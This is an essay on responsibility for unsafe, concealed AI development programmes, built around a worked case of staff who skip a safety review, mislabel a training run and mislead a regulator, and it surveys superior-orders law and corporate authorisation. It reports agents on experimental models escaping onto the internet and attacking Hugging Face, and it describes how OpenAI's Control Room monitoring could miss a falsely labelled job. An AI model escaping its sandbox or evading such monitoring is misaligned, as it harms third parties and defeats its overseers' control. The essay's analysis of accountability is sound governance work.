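# Who answers for unsafe secret programmes in AI organisations: orders, authorisation and deniability

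## Roles, kinds of responsibility and a worked case

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. They publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards a model needs before the company trains it further, uses it internally or releases it. These rules work only if staff follow them and outsiders, such as regulators, learn whether they did. When a company or a government agency runs a dangerous AI project in breach of its rules and hides it, the project is seldom the work of one person. Someone senior wants a result, managers give instructions to achieve it, staff each do part of the work, and somebody later describes it to a board, a regulator or a legislature.

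Lawyers and philosophers asked who answers for such a chain long before AI. Courts have dealt with soldiers who obeyed criminal orders, with accomplices, and with company officers who signed nothing. Philosophers have asked how anyone can be to blame when a hundred people each did a little. The answers depend on what a person did, what the person knew, and which kind of responsibility is in question.

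### From training run to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of 18 November 2026, divides the life of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances. During research, the model runs in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that it should be unable to reach beyond. During internal deployment, the company's own staff use the model, before or without any public release. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that employees can then give the model more access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, which increases the risk. External deployment gives customers access to the model.

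Much of the danger comes before release. A model in development may not yet have completed its safety training, as OpenAI notes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, so the internal version can be less restrained than the one released to the public.

A review can be missed at any of these stages. A team can start or continue a training run before anyone has looked at the evidence. Staff can drift into using a research model for everyday work, so that internal deployment happens without anyone deciding on it. A product group can present a new model as a small update to one that has already passed. Or someone can give the run a false label, so that reviewers look at the wrong thing or at nothing.

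OpenAI has built a system called Control Room that gives every research job its own identifier, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, in the Russian-language outlet The Insider. The software running a model must get permission from Control Room before the model produces output. Any job in which the model works as an AI agent, pursuing a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, needs an approved safety justification, and the company keeps checking for models running outside the system. These checks should catch a job that has no approval. They would presumably do less to stop an engineer who falsely files a new job under an already approved project, unless somebody compares the job with its label.

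The usual motive for skipping a review is to save time and computing power. IT之家 reports that OpenAI conceded its new safety procedures slow releases down, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. The rules are also new. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues, and that it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. Until the company requires this documentation, nobody can accuse an employee who omits it of skipping a required step.

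### Legitimate secrecy and covert work

A covert programme is work hidden from people entitled to know of it, such as a board, a safety reviewer, a regulator or a legislature. The definition excludes secrecy towards people who have no claim to the information, which wrongs nobody. For example, a developer keeps trade secrets such as its training methods from rivals and the details of its defences from hackers, and a defence ministry classifies a project so that foreign governments do not learn of it.

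The main questions are who is kept uninformed and whether a statute, a contract or the company's own rules gave that person a right to know. The reason for withholding the information is also a useful clue. In November 2026 OpenAI let outside assessors examine its models. One was Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Readers of such a report know that something is missing, whereas a person entitled to ask about a covert programme does not know it exists.

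### The worked case

A developer has published a safety framework that requires a review before any large training run. A run is due, but its review has not happened. An executive tells senior staff that the schedule must hold. A vice-president tells a manager to proceed without the review. The manager tells an engineer to start the run and record it under another project's name, and the engineer does both. Later, a regulator asks about the run, and a policy officer replies that the review took place.

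In such a chain, the originator is the person whose decision starts the programme, an intermediary passes an instruction down, and an executor performs the ordered act. Several people in this case do not fit a single position.

| Person | Act | Place in the chain | What the case leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | Says that the schedule must hold | Originator, if the remark amounted to an instruction to drop the review | Whether the executive knew that the schedule left no time for it |
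| Vice-president | Tells the manager to proceed without the review | Originator of the decision to skip it | Whether the vice-president had any power to waive it |
| Manager | Passes the instruction on and adds the false project name | Intermediary for the run, originator of the false record | Whether the false name was the manager's own idea |
| Engineer | Starts the run and enters the false name | Executor | Whether the engineer knew that the review was missing |
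| Policy officer | Tells the regulator that the review took place | No part in starting the run; makes the false statement | Whether the officer believed it |

Skipping the review violates the framework. The false name makes the run covert because it hides the run from reviewers who are entitled under the framework to see it. The policy officer's answer hides it from the regulator too. What the executive says is normal for a company with a deadline.

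In a variant of the case, a government agency is the customer and the work is classified. The company's usual reviewers may then lack the clearance to see the run, and the regulator may have no right to ask about it. Safety officials in the agency, an inspector general and a legislative committee that oversees secret work probably do have that right. Classification lawfully keeps the run secret from nearly everyone, but if the vice-president and the manager also hide from those overseers that the review is missing, the programme is covert in the same sense as before.

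### Unsafe and unlawful

If the model in the worked case is good at breaking into computers and its sandbox has known holes, the run is dangerous but not necessarily illegal, even if it breaches the company's safety framework. A company writes its own framework and can rewrite it, as OpenAI was doing in August 2026. Breaching the framework is a legal wrong only where a statute, a contract or some general legal duty attaches consequences to the breach. A developer can also break the law without endangering anyone, for example by filing a required form a week late.

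California is now testing how far its general laws reach. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for roughly two and a half days. On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* under the state's ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices and its law of public nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, assured the public that it tested them under strict control, and failed to comply with its own internal policies. The last two allegations show how voluntary rules can have legal consequences, since a company that advertises a safeguard and does not apply it may have deceived its customers even if no law required the safeguard. OpenAI's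 spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The court has not yet ruled on the claims.

Legal doctrines about chains of command depend on an act being unlawful, and an unsafe act may be lawful. An engineer charged with a crime may plead superior orders, but needs no such defence if starting the run was not a crime. Soldiers must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, one whose illegality would be obvious to a person of ordinary understanding, but this duty does not cover an order that is reckless but lawful. Criminal complicity also requires a crime. The legal doctrines may therefore not apply to much of the worked case, so the argument there has to rely on their moral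 versions.

### Kinds of responsibility

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), Porter, Ryan and colleagues follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in sorting responsibility into causal, role, legal and moral kinds. Legal responsibility divides into civil and criminal, and some occupations add a professional kind.

A person is causally responsible for an outcome if their act was one of its causes. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were together enough to produce the result, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. The vice-president's instruction, the manager's message, the engineer's command and the available computers were together enough to start the run. Without the engineer's command, the other conditions would not have been enough, so the command was a cause even if a colleague would otherwise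 have typed the same thing. The policy officer, who spoke afterwards, did not cause the run but did cause the regulator's false belief.

Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. Porter and colleagues propose that an assigned role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. For example, they say nobody should task an engineer with delivering on time if that conflicts with the engineer's duty to make the product acceptably safe. By that standard, the executive in the worked case was wrong to insist on a schedule that left no room for the review, whether or not the remark was a coded order.

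Moral responsibility has two parts, being the author of an act and being open to blame for it, and the two often don't match. An engineer who enters the false name under threat of dismissal is still the author of the false record, though most people would blame the engineer less than the manager who made the threat. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems can be causes and have tasks but cannot bear moral or legal responsibility, so replacing the engineer with an AI agent would remove a person who could answer for the act without adding another.

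Civil responsibility means that a court can order someone to pay or to stop. Criminal responsibility means punishment, and prosecutors must meet a much higher standard of proof. Professional responsibility means answering to the standards of an occupation, and a person who breaches them can lose the right to practise. If the policy officer is a lawyer, a disciplinary body may investigate the false answer whatever the criminal courts do. The engineer probably has no professional licence to lose.

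### The criminal act and the state of mind

A crime generally requires a wrongful act or omission and a culpable state of mind, which lawyers call the *actus reus* and the *mens rea*. American lawyers commonly rank four states of mind, following the Model Penal Code, a template on which many states drew for their statutes. Suppose that the model escapes during the run and disables a hospital's network:

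- A person acts with purpose if disabling the network is what they want.
- A person acts with knowledge if they do not want it but are practically certain that it will happen.
- A person is reckless if they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway.
- A person is negligent if they are unaware of such a risk but ought to have been aware of it.

Most ordinary American criminal statutes require a defendant to know the facts, but not to know that the conduct is illegal, according to *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide for practitioners. Nobody in the worked case wants a hospital to lose its network or is certain that it will, so a prosecutor would have to argue recklessness or negligence for that harm. But the manager chose the false project name to mislead, so the state of mind there is hardly in doubt.

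Recklessness has been hard to prove against people who build technology. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, arguing that executives knew of the defect and disregarded it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. Just Security contrasts these cases with that of Marjorie Knoller, whose two dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 earlier incidents and repeated warnings to muzzle and train them. A jury convicted her on every count, including second-degree murder, and California's Supreme Court later held that the murder charge required awareness that her conduct endangered another person's life.

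Knoller had received repeated, specific warnings. In the worked case, a safety review would have produced such warnings, and by cancelling it the vice-president also prevented the creation of much of the evidence that anyone knew of the danger. The criminal law doctrine of wilful blindness covers people who avoid finding out, but the prosecutor still has to show that they suspected what they would have found.

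### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the general difficulty "the problem of many hands". In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) observed that many officials contribute in many ways to the decisions of a modern state, which makes it hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any one of them. In the version of the essay reprinted in *The Problem of Many Hands*, Thompson (2004) wrote that the difficulty arises "even in principle", which means that better records would not remove it.

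*Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) notes that engineers in AI companies often see their job as ensuring the quality of a particular product and expect managers or liability officers to deal with wider effects. Managers, in turn, see their duty as delivering products and revenue. Each group can therefore believe in good faith that safety is someone else's task.

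A company can pay compensation and change its procedures, and Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts that it should face fines and condemnation, but he objects to blaming the company alone. If only the organisation is responsible, then either all its members are equally to blame or all are excused, and an engineer who protested is judged the same as the vice-president who gave the instruction. The California suit names two OpenAI entities and a hundred unidentified defendants. In remarks reported in the L.A. Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026), Bonta attributed the Hugging Face attack to "an internal culture" at the company. That explanation may be right, but it does not identify anyone who could be called to testify or made to resign.

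Blaming only the person at the top is quick and looks stern. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) describes a familiar ritual in which a leader "takes responsibility", suffers few consequences, and so cuts short the search for anyone else responsible. In the worked case, the executive could apologise for a failure of oversight, and nobody would ask who came up with the false project name.

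Blaming everyone equally treats people who caused none of the harm as though they had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* reports the objection that this is unjust to individuals, and the opposing worry that some grave harms really are the work of the whole group. Equal blame also gives employees no reason to speak up, since they will be blamed whether or not they do.

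Thompson proposes judging each person separately. On his view, people are responsible for an outcome to the degree that they caused it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejects the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" because it would clear not only the engineer but every replacement, leaving no one responsible for something that people plainly did. He also recommends describing outcomes narrowly. Even if no one caused an entire oil spill, a particular person may have failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well.

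In the worked case, responsibility is easier to assign when each act is described narrowly. The question of who is responsible for the hospital's network has no simple answer, but one person decided that there would be no review, one proposed the false name, one typed it in, and one gave the regulator a false answer. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that conclusions like Thompson's, that responsibility is difficult to assign even "in principle", are too hasty and arise mainly from the method philosophers have used. They seem to be right about a short chain with a paper trail. Thompson himself thinks we can take individual responsibility much further than people usually try to.

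He also concedes that the harm from a large disaster can exceed the sum of what individuals did wrong. He proposes appointing named overseers in advance who answer for how the organisation is built, and who are independent enough to resist pressure and informed enough to see trouble coming. These two qualities conflict, because overseers get the best information by being close to the people they are supposed to watch. Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI has the same tension. Its team of six works inside the company for four months, but thezvi reports that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

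## The defence of superior orders

If prosecutors charged the engineer in the worked case with a crime, the engineer would probably reply that the manager had ordered it. A defendant who pleads superior orders admits the act but denies guilt because someone with authority over them ordered it. Most of the law on this plea comes from war crimes trials. Courts and treaties have applied three different rules: an order excuses the subordinate, an order never excuses but may reduce the punishment, or an order excuses unless the subordinate knew it was unlawful or its illegality was obvious.

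### Three rules

At the start of the twentieth century, the usual view was that a superior's order excused the soldier who obeyed it. Charles Garraway, a member of the British delegation in the negotiations over the International Criminal Court (ICC), traces the history in Articles of War's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024). He quotes the jurist Lassa Oppenheim, who wrote in 1906 that soldiers may not be punished for violations their commanders ordered, since the commanders are "alone responsible". People then thought of a soldier as a tool, like a gun, so punishing him seemed odd.

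Germany's supreme court drew on the same idea in 1921, when it tried Karl Neumann, a submarine commander who had sunk the British hospital ship Dover Castle. The German Admiralty, which accused the Allies of moving troops on hospital ships, had allowed such attacks under certain conditions. The court acquitted Neumann and declared that all civilised nations accept that a superior's orders protect a subordinate from liability. But it also accepted that Neumann had believed the sinking was lawful, so the case supports an unlimited defence less strongly than the declaration suggests.

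Weeks later the same court limited this defence. A German submarine had sunk another hospital ship, the Llandovery Castle, and its commander, Helmut Patzig, had ordered his officers to fire on survivors in the lifeboats. The judges held that subordinates need not question orders and can normally assume they are legal, but they cannot do so when everybody, including the accused, knows that the order is against the law. The court convicted the two officers on trial because they knew "as naval officers by profession" that killing defenceless people was a crime. An appeal later overturned the verdict because Patzig, who had fled, bore most of the guilt.

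The Allies were stricter in 1945. Under Article 8 of the London Charter, which set up the Nuremberg tribunal, the fact that a defendant had acted on orders "shall not free him from responsibility, but may be considered in mitigation". American negotiators had wanted to let the judges decide whether an order could be a defence. According to Garraway, the Soviet delegate, Iona Nikitchenko, settled the matter by asking whether major criminals could properly be said to be carrying out a superior's order. *Historical Origins of International Criminal Law* (2015) likewise says the defence was refused because the crimes were so grave and the defendants so senior. Neither reason applies well to a private or a junior engineer. In a later trial of German generals, the Hostage Case, American judges went back to asking whether the order was manifestly illegal and whether the accused knew it was.

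American military law also makes the defence conditional. Under Rule 916(d) of the Manual for Courts-Martial, orders are a defence unless the accused knew that they were unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known it. Lieutenant William Calley, whose platoon killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968, said that he had followed orders, but a court martial convicted him of murder. On appeal, his lawyers asked for a more lenient test, based on what a soldier of the least understanding would have known, and in 1973 the Court of Military Appeals refused. The Secretary of the Army, Howard Callaway, nevertheless reduced the sentence, citing Calley's belief that he had orders as one reason.

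In 1957, an Israeli court gave the best-known description of a manifestly unlawful order, after border police shot villagers at Kafr Qasim. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that a warning should fly over such an order "like a black flag". The judges held that soldiers need not examine the legality of every order and are not entitled to disobey one because they privately feel it may be illegal, but that they must refuse a manifestly unlawful one.

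### Article 33 of the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that founded the ICC, combines these positions. Under Article 33, an order from a government or a superior, "whether military or civilian", does not relieve a person of responsibility unless the person meets all three of the article's conditions.

- **The person was under a legal obligation to obey.** A soldier normally is. In its judgment on Al Hassan, who had served the armed group Ansar Dine in Timbuktu, the ICC implicitly accepted that an unrecognised government can also create such an obligation. Fin-Jasper Langmack, a German Foreign Office lawyer writing in a private capacity in Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, approves, since the group punished disobedience severely whatever lawyers in The Hague thought of its laws.
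- **The person did not know that the order was unlawful.** This condition concerns what the defendant actually knew. An officer whose legal adviser has just told him that an attack would be a war crime fails it, even if other officers would have been unsure.
- **The order was not manifestly unlawful.** An honest defendant can still fail here, because the illegality may have been obvious to anyone else. Article 33 treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, which leaves the defence available mainly for war crimes.

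Article 33 was a compromise. One group of states argued that an order to commit an international crime is always unlawful and so cannot create a duty to obey. The other, led by the United States, replied that soldiers often cannot tell whether an order is lawful, and that the law should not make them choose between punishment for disobedience and punishment for a crime. Garraway thinks it unlikely that any case decided under the strict Nuremberg wording would have come out differently under Article 33. If he is right, the choice of rule matters most when an order's legality is in real doubt, and makes little difference in cases such as massacres.

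The judges in Al Hassan narrowed the defence further by holding that it protects only people who commit a crime themselves, not those who aid or contribute to it. Langmack objects that a soldier ordered to help has the same dilemma, and that someone arranging supplies from a distant command centre may find it even harder to see what the order is for. His objection seems strong, because most people in a long chain of command only help, and they often know the least.

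### Moral choice and duress

In 1950 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, restated the law applied at Nuremberg. Under Principle IV, a person who acted on orders remains responsible "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". The Commission omitted the Nuremberg Charter's words on mitigation and left sentencing to the courts. According to the minutes of the International Law Commission (1950), one member argued that a future criminal code could still allow mitigation, or even a complete defence, without contradicting the Charter.

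The condition's wording conflates two excuses, threat and ignorance. It clearly protects someone who obeys at gunpoint. It is less clear whether it protects someone who does not know that the order is criminal, because that person can choose whether to obey but does not see a choice between right and wrong.

Vallini (2026), in *Ordine guidance, ordine coercion*, separates the plea of superior orders from duress by distinguishing two kinds of order. A subordinate takes a "guidance" order as information about what is permitted, and obeys it because they mistakenly believe the act is lawful. A subordinate obeys a "coercive" order because they fear what will follow a refusal. The plea of superior orders applies to the mistaken belief, and duress applies to the fear. A defendant can plead duress even after obeying an order they knew to be criminal, or after a threat from someone with no authority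 at all, such as a kidnapper. Duress generally requires a threat of death or serious injury.

The case of Dražen Erdemović shows the difference between pleading superior orders and pleading duress. He took part in shooting prisoners from Srebrenica in 1995, and said that his commanders had threatened to kill him if he refused. The order was manifestly unlawful and he knew it, so he could not rely on superior orders, but he could still plead duress. The Yugoslavia tribunal held that duress could reduce his sentence but could not excuse killing innocent people. Ceccaroni (2026) calls the tribunal's approach "more rigorous" than that of some earlier courts.

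German defendants after the Second World War made a similar plea, *Befehlsnotstand*, claiming that they had broken the law because refusing the order would have risked death or physical harm. The threat of losing rank or being transferred to a penal unit was not enough. The plea often succeeded in the 1950s and 1960s. Then the central office that investigated Nazi crimes looked for people who had refused to take part in killings, and found no case in which refusal had led to severe punishment. Superiors usually transferred those who refused, and sometimes demoted them or sent them to the front.

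The German army executed soldiers who disobeyed lawful orders, so fear of punishment had some basis. But the historian Sven Felix Kellerhoff argues that men in the killing squads feared exclusion from their group more than punishment. Such social pressure can move people to do terrible things, though the law does not treat it as duress. The findings also give reason to check what happened to people who refused before accepting that refusal was impossible.

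### The case for excusing obedience

An argument for excusing subordinates needs three premises: they have a duty to obey, they cannot judge the order, and they would suffer severely for refusing.

Soldiers have a duty to obey, and the state can imprison them for breaking it. In *Parker v. Levy* (1974), the US Supreme Court spoke of a "fundamental necessity for obedience" in the armed forces (Reason, 2026). But the duty covers only lawful orders, so it does not by itself excuse a soldier who obeys an unlawful one. It helps only if the soldier could not tell whether the order was lawful. Employees have a weaker duty, because their contracts oblige them to follow reasonable instructions but not to commit crimes, and they can usually leave by giving notice.

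The claim that subordinates cannot judge an order is strongest in combat. A gunner told to shell a building may not know who is inside and has no time to find out. Hersch Lauterpacht wrote in his 1952 edition of Oppenheim's treatise that soldiers cannot be expected to weigh an order's legal merits "scrupulously", and that the rules of war are often controversial. Vallini pays particular attention to instinctive obedience as a basis for a separate defence, which fits a soldier who must act within seconds. An engineer preparing a training run normally has days, and can ask a colleague or a lawyer. But the engineer may not have the facts, especially if managers have concealed that the review is missing.

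A soldier who disobeys an order can be imprisoned if a court later finds that the order was lawful. An employee who refuses risks losing a salary, unvested shares and perhaps a visa. Resigning is a lot to ask of an engineer who supports a family and whose right to live in the country depends on the job. Most people would blame that engineer less than a wealthy colleague who could easily leave, but few would accept the loss of a job as an excuse for seriously endangering strangers.

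The premises therefore all hold for a soldier given an ambiguous order in battle. They usually hold only in part for a civilian employee, which is a reason to reduce the employee's blame but not to remove it.

### Why employees have no such defence

Under ordinary criminal law, a boss's order is generally no defence for an employee who commits a crime. The Model Penal Code, for instance, limits the defence of superior orders to members of the armed services who do not know that the order is unlawful.

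One reason is that a manager's authority comes from the company, which has no power to suspend the criminal law. If an instruction excused the person who carried it out, a company could protect its staff from prosecution by giving orders. Under Oppenheim's rule, the commander was at least held responsible in the soldier's place. If an employee were excused and the executive had never explicitly given the order, nobody might be held responsible.

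The other reason is that existing rules already cover most of the sympathetic cases. An employee who honestly believes that a review took place may lack the state of mind that the offence requires. One whose manager threatens violence can plead duress. The main gap is that an employee who is wrong about the law has no excuse. *Obeying Restraints* (2016) describes the military plea as a specialised "mistake of law" doctrine, which departs from the usual principle that ignorance of the law is no excuse. The state makes this exception because it punishes soldiers for disobeying. Employers cannot imprison anyone, so this justification does not extend to their employees. Relying on a public official's permission raises separate issues, since officials can sometimes make an act lawful.

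### The American dispute over illegal orders

In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds released a video reminding service members and intelligence staff that they can, and must, refuse illegal orders. President Trump called it seditious behaviour. On 5 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and began proceedings that could have reduced his retired rank and pay. Hegseth said he pursued only Kelly because the others were outside the Pentagon's jurisdiction, according to Fox News' *Federal judge blocks Pentagon from demoting Mark Kelly over controversial military video*.

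Rizzo reports in *Judge halts Hegseth’s bid to punish Sen. Kelly* that the censure letter accused Kelly of having "undermined the chain of command" and "counseled disobedience". Hegseth also said that Kelly had encouraged troops to refuse lawful orders by describing lawful operations as illegal. In court, the government relied mainly on *Parker v. Levy*, in which the Supreme Court upheld the prison sentence of an active-duty officer who had urged soldiers to disobey deployment orders during the Vietnam War. Bowden reports in *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s plan to punish Mark Kelly* that many Republicans dismissed the idea that Trump would ever issue an unlawful order.

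Kelly's lawyers answered that he had repeated an established rule: troops must presume that orders are lawful, except for a "patently illegal order, such as one that directs the commission of a crime". According to States United's *Kelly v. Hegseth*, 41 former military leaders agreed, calling his remarks a "restatement of a settled principle of military law". On 12 February 2026, Judge Richard Leon blocked the punishment on free speech grounds. He noted that courts had never extended the limits on active-duty soldiers' speech to retired soldiers.

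The government appealed. At the 7 May hearing, Judge Florence Pan called the right to disobey illegal orders "a textbook example" of what the military academies teach, while Judge Karen Henderson seemed more sympathetic to the government, according to Cole's *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly* (2026). The appeal was still open in mid-September, when RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026) described the case as active.

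The court case is about who may speak, and it does not address the harder problem that troops face. The lawmakers spoke of "illegal" orders without naming any, while the rule that Kelly's lawyers cited covers only patently illegal ones. When an order may be illegal but does not look it, the law favours obedience, because a soldier who obeys has a defence and one who refuses risks being wrong. Critics of the video have a point that a general reminder does not help someone decide about a particular order, but this is hardly a reason to punish the person who gave the reminder rather than give troops better legal advice.

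### An order to skip a safety test

Most unsafe orders in AI development probably fall into this uncertain area. Anyone can see that shooting people in lifeboats is wrong, but starting a training run looks the same whether or not the review has taken place, and any harm comes later and through a machine. There may be no law requiring the review, and even if there is, the engineer may reasonably think that a vice-president can waive it.

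Competent researchers also disagree about how likely a given model is to escape its sandbox, how much damage it could do and whether a particular test would reveal the problem. A manager can often find a respected expert who thinks the test is a waste of time, and the manager may sincerely agree. If staff had to refuse only manifestly unlawful orders, they could carry out nearly every order that worries safety researchers.

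The military test has a weakness as a moral guide, because it considers how obviously illegal an order is but not how bad the outcome could be. If a run has a one in a hundred chance of disabling hospitals, the order is not obviously criminal, but the engineer has a strong moral reason to stop and ask. Asking is also far less dangerous in an office, where a company can survive a two-day delay, than in battle, where an argument could get a platoon killed. So the moral threshold for questioning an order should be much lower for AI staff than the legal threshold for soldiers. The threshold for refusing outright should probably be higher than for asking, because no laboratory could work if every employee vetoed every risk they disliked.

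Concealment makes an order easier to judge. The engineer may be unable to tell whether the model is dangerous but can tell that a project name is false. A person of ordinary understanding would wonder why the manager wanted a false name if the vice-president had properly waived the review. The name may have an innocent purpose, such as hiding the project from competitors, and the engineer could check by asking whether the reviewers know about the project.

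Expertise can also count against the subordinate. The judges in the Llandovery Castle case relied on what the defendants knew as professional naval officers. An engineer who has reported holes in the sandbox cannot claim to know as little about the risks as a new recruit.

### The engineer's plea

Suppose a statute made it a crime to start a run without a review, and also a crime to disguise a run in the records. Article 33 would not apply, since it covers only crimes within the ICC's jurisdiction, but the other rules would give different results.

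| Rule | Starting the run | Entering the false name |
|---|---|---|
| An order excuses | Not guilty; whoever gave the order answers for it | Not guilty, for the same reason |
| An order never excuses | Guilty, perhaps with a lighter sentence | Guilty, perhaps with a lighter sentence |
| American military rule, if the engineer were in uniform | Probably not guilty, unless the engineer knew that the order was unlawful | Probably guilty if the engineer saw that the name would mislead reviewers |
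| Ordinary criminal law, for a civilian | Depends on the state of mind the statute requires | Guilty if the engineer meant to mislead |

The engineer is a civilian, so the last row applies. An engineer who believed that the review had taken place and that the project name was a billing code might have a good defence, but it would be a defence of mistake. The threat of dismissal would not amount to duress, though a judge might take it into account at sentencing.

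A defendant who pleads superior orders also has to show that there was an order, and the people who gave it may deny it. During the Boer War, Australian officers on trial for killing prisoners said that they had acted on Lord Kitchener's instruction to take no prisoners. The alleged instruction was oral, Kitchener and his staff denied it, and the court convicted the men. The engineer in the worked case could produce the manager's message, if there was one. The executive said only that the schedule must hold, and the engineer could not rely on that remark as an order to falsify a record.

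The engineer is morally less to blame than the manager, but how much less depends on what the engineer knew, what would have happened if they had refused, and whether they asked any questions. An engineer who knew that the review was missing and typed the false name without objecting still chose to deceive the reviewers.

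## What a company's approval can and cannot excuse

The manager in the worked case has a better defence than the engineer. The vice-president said to proceed without the review, and may have had the power to waive it. The manager can therefore claim to have been allowed to skip the review, which, if true, is a stronger defence than having been told to skip it.

### Orders and permissions

An order requires a person to do something, while an authorisation permits it. Someone who obeys an order to do wrong has still done wrong and needs an excuse, but a valid authorisation can mean that there was no wrong to excuse. For example, a locksmith who breaks into a stranger's house commits a crime, but opening the door at the owner's request is legitimate work. Because permission does not pressure anyone to act, a person whose authorisation turns out to be invalid cannot fall back on the defence that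 they had no choice.

In the message, the vice-president both orders the manager to start the run and claims to waive the review. The order gives a civilian little legal protection, so the manager has to rely on the waiver, which is valid only if the vice-president had the authority to grant it.

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of authority. An employee has the first, actual authority, when they reasonably believe, from what the company has communicated to them, that it wants them to take the action. The company can communicate this through a job description, a written policy or a habit of approving similar decisions. A vice-president who has set schedules for years probably has actual authority over schedules, but not necessarily over safety reviews.

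Apparent authority protects people who deal with the company. If a company lets a vice-president appear able to sign contracts, a supplier who reasonably believes it can hold the company to the contract, even if the chief executive had privately forbidden the vice-president to sign. The appearance must come from the company's conduct, not just from the vice-president's claim to be in charge. The doctrine determines whether the company is bound, but it does not turn a breach of the company's rules into compliance. A manager is also harder to mislead than a supplier, because the manager can check the safety framework to see who may waive a review.

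### What a company cannot waive

A company can waive only its own rights. OpenAI can permit testers to break into its own servers, which would otherwise be a computer crime, but it could not have permitted anyone to break into Hugging Face's. A company also cannot exempt its staff from a statute. An employee who wrongfully injures an outsider is generally liable even if the employer approved every step, and the approval mostly helps the victim sue the employer as well.

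The best-documented internal approval in an AI company concerns copyright law rather than safety. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors sued Meta for copying their books to train its Llama language models. Some copies came from LibGen, an online library of pirated books, which Meta employees had described internally as "a data set we know to be pirated". Court filings that became public in January 2025 quote a memo recording that, "after escalation to MZ", the AI team "has been approved to use LibGen". MZ is Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. In a deposition, Zuckerberg said he had not really heard of LibGen. The memo's wording does not show whether he gave the approval himself or somebody else gave it after raising the matter with him.

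Meta argued in court that training on the books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law, not that an executive's approval made the copying lawful. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on fair use, but stressed that the authors who sued had made the wrong arguments and had not shown enough evidence of harm to the market for their books. He did not declare Meta's conduct lawful in general, and he left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them. The executive's approval could settle whether the staff were breaking Meta's rules, but it had no bearing on whether Meta was infringing the authors' rights.

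### When a broken promise becomes a broken law

A company can change its own rules, and AI developers often do. Anthropic's public log of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists several small breaches that the company found in 2024. In one, it finished a round of evaluations three days late, and it responded partly by extending the permitted interval from three months to six. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, recounts that the first version of the policy also committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The version that Anthropic adopted in February 2026, after several revisions, does not promise to meet the company's strictest recommendations regardless of what competitors do.

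New promises can be just as flexible. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the company's measures voluntary first steps that the company hopes to formalise. Until it does, an executive who shortened the wait would probably not be breaking the law, only the company's promise.

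Statutes have started to change this. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve companies' frameworks, observes that new legislation increasingly treats these documents as a way for outsiders to hold developers to account. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A company that skips a review required by its framework breaks state law and faces a civil penalty. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

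The company still chooses most of what it promises and can amend the framework later, but it has to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal department also oversees updates, and material ones go to a committee of the board. A vice-president does not amend the framework by cancelling a review in a private message.

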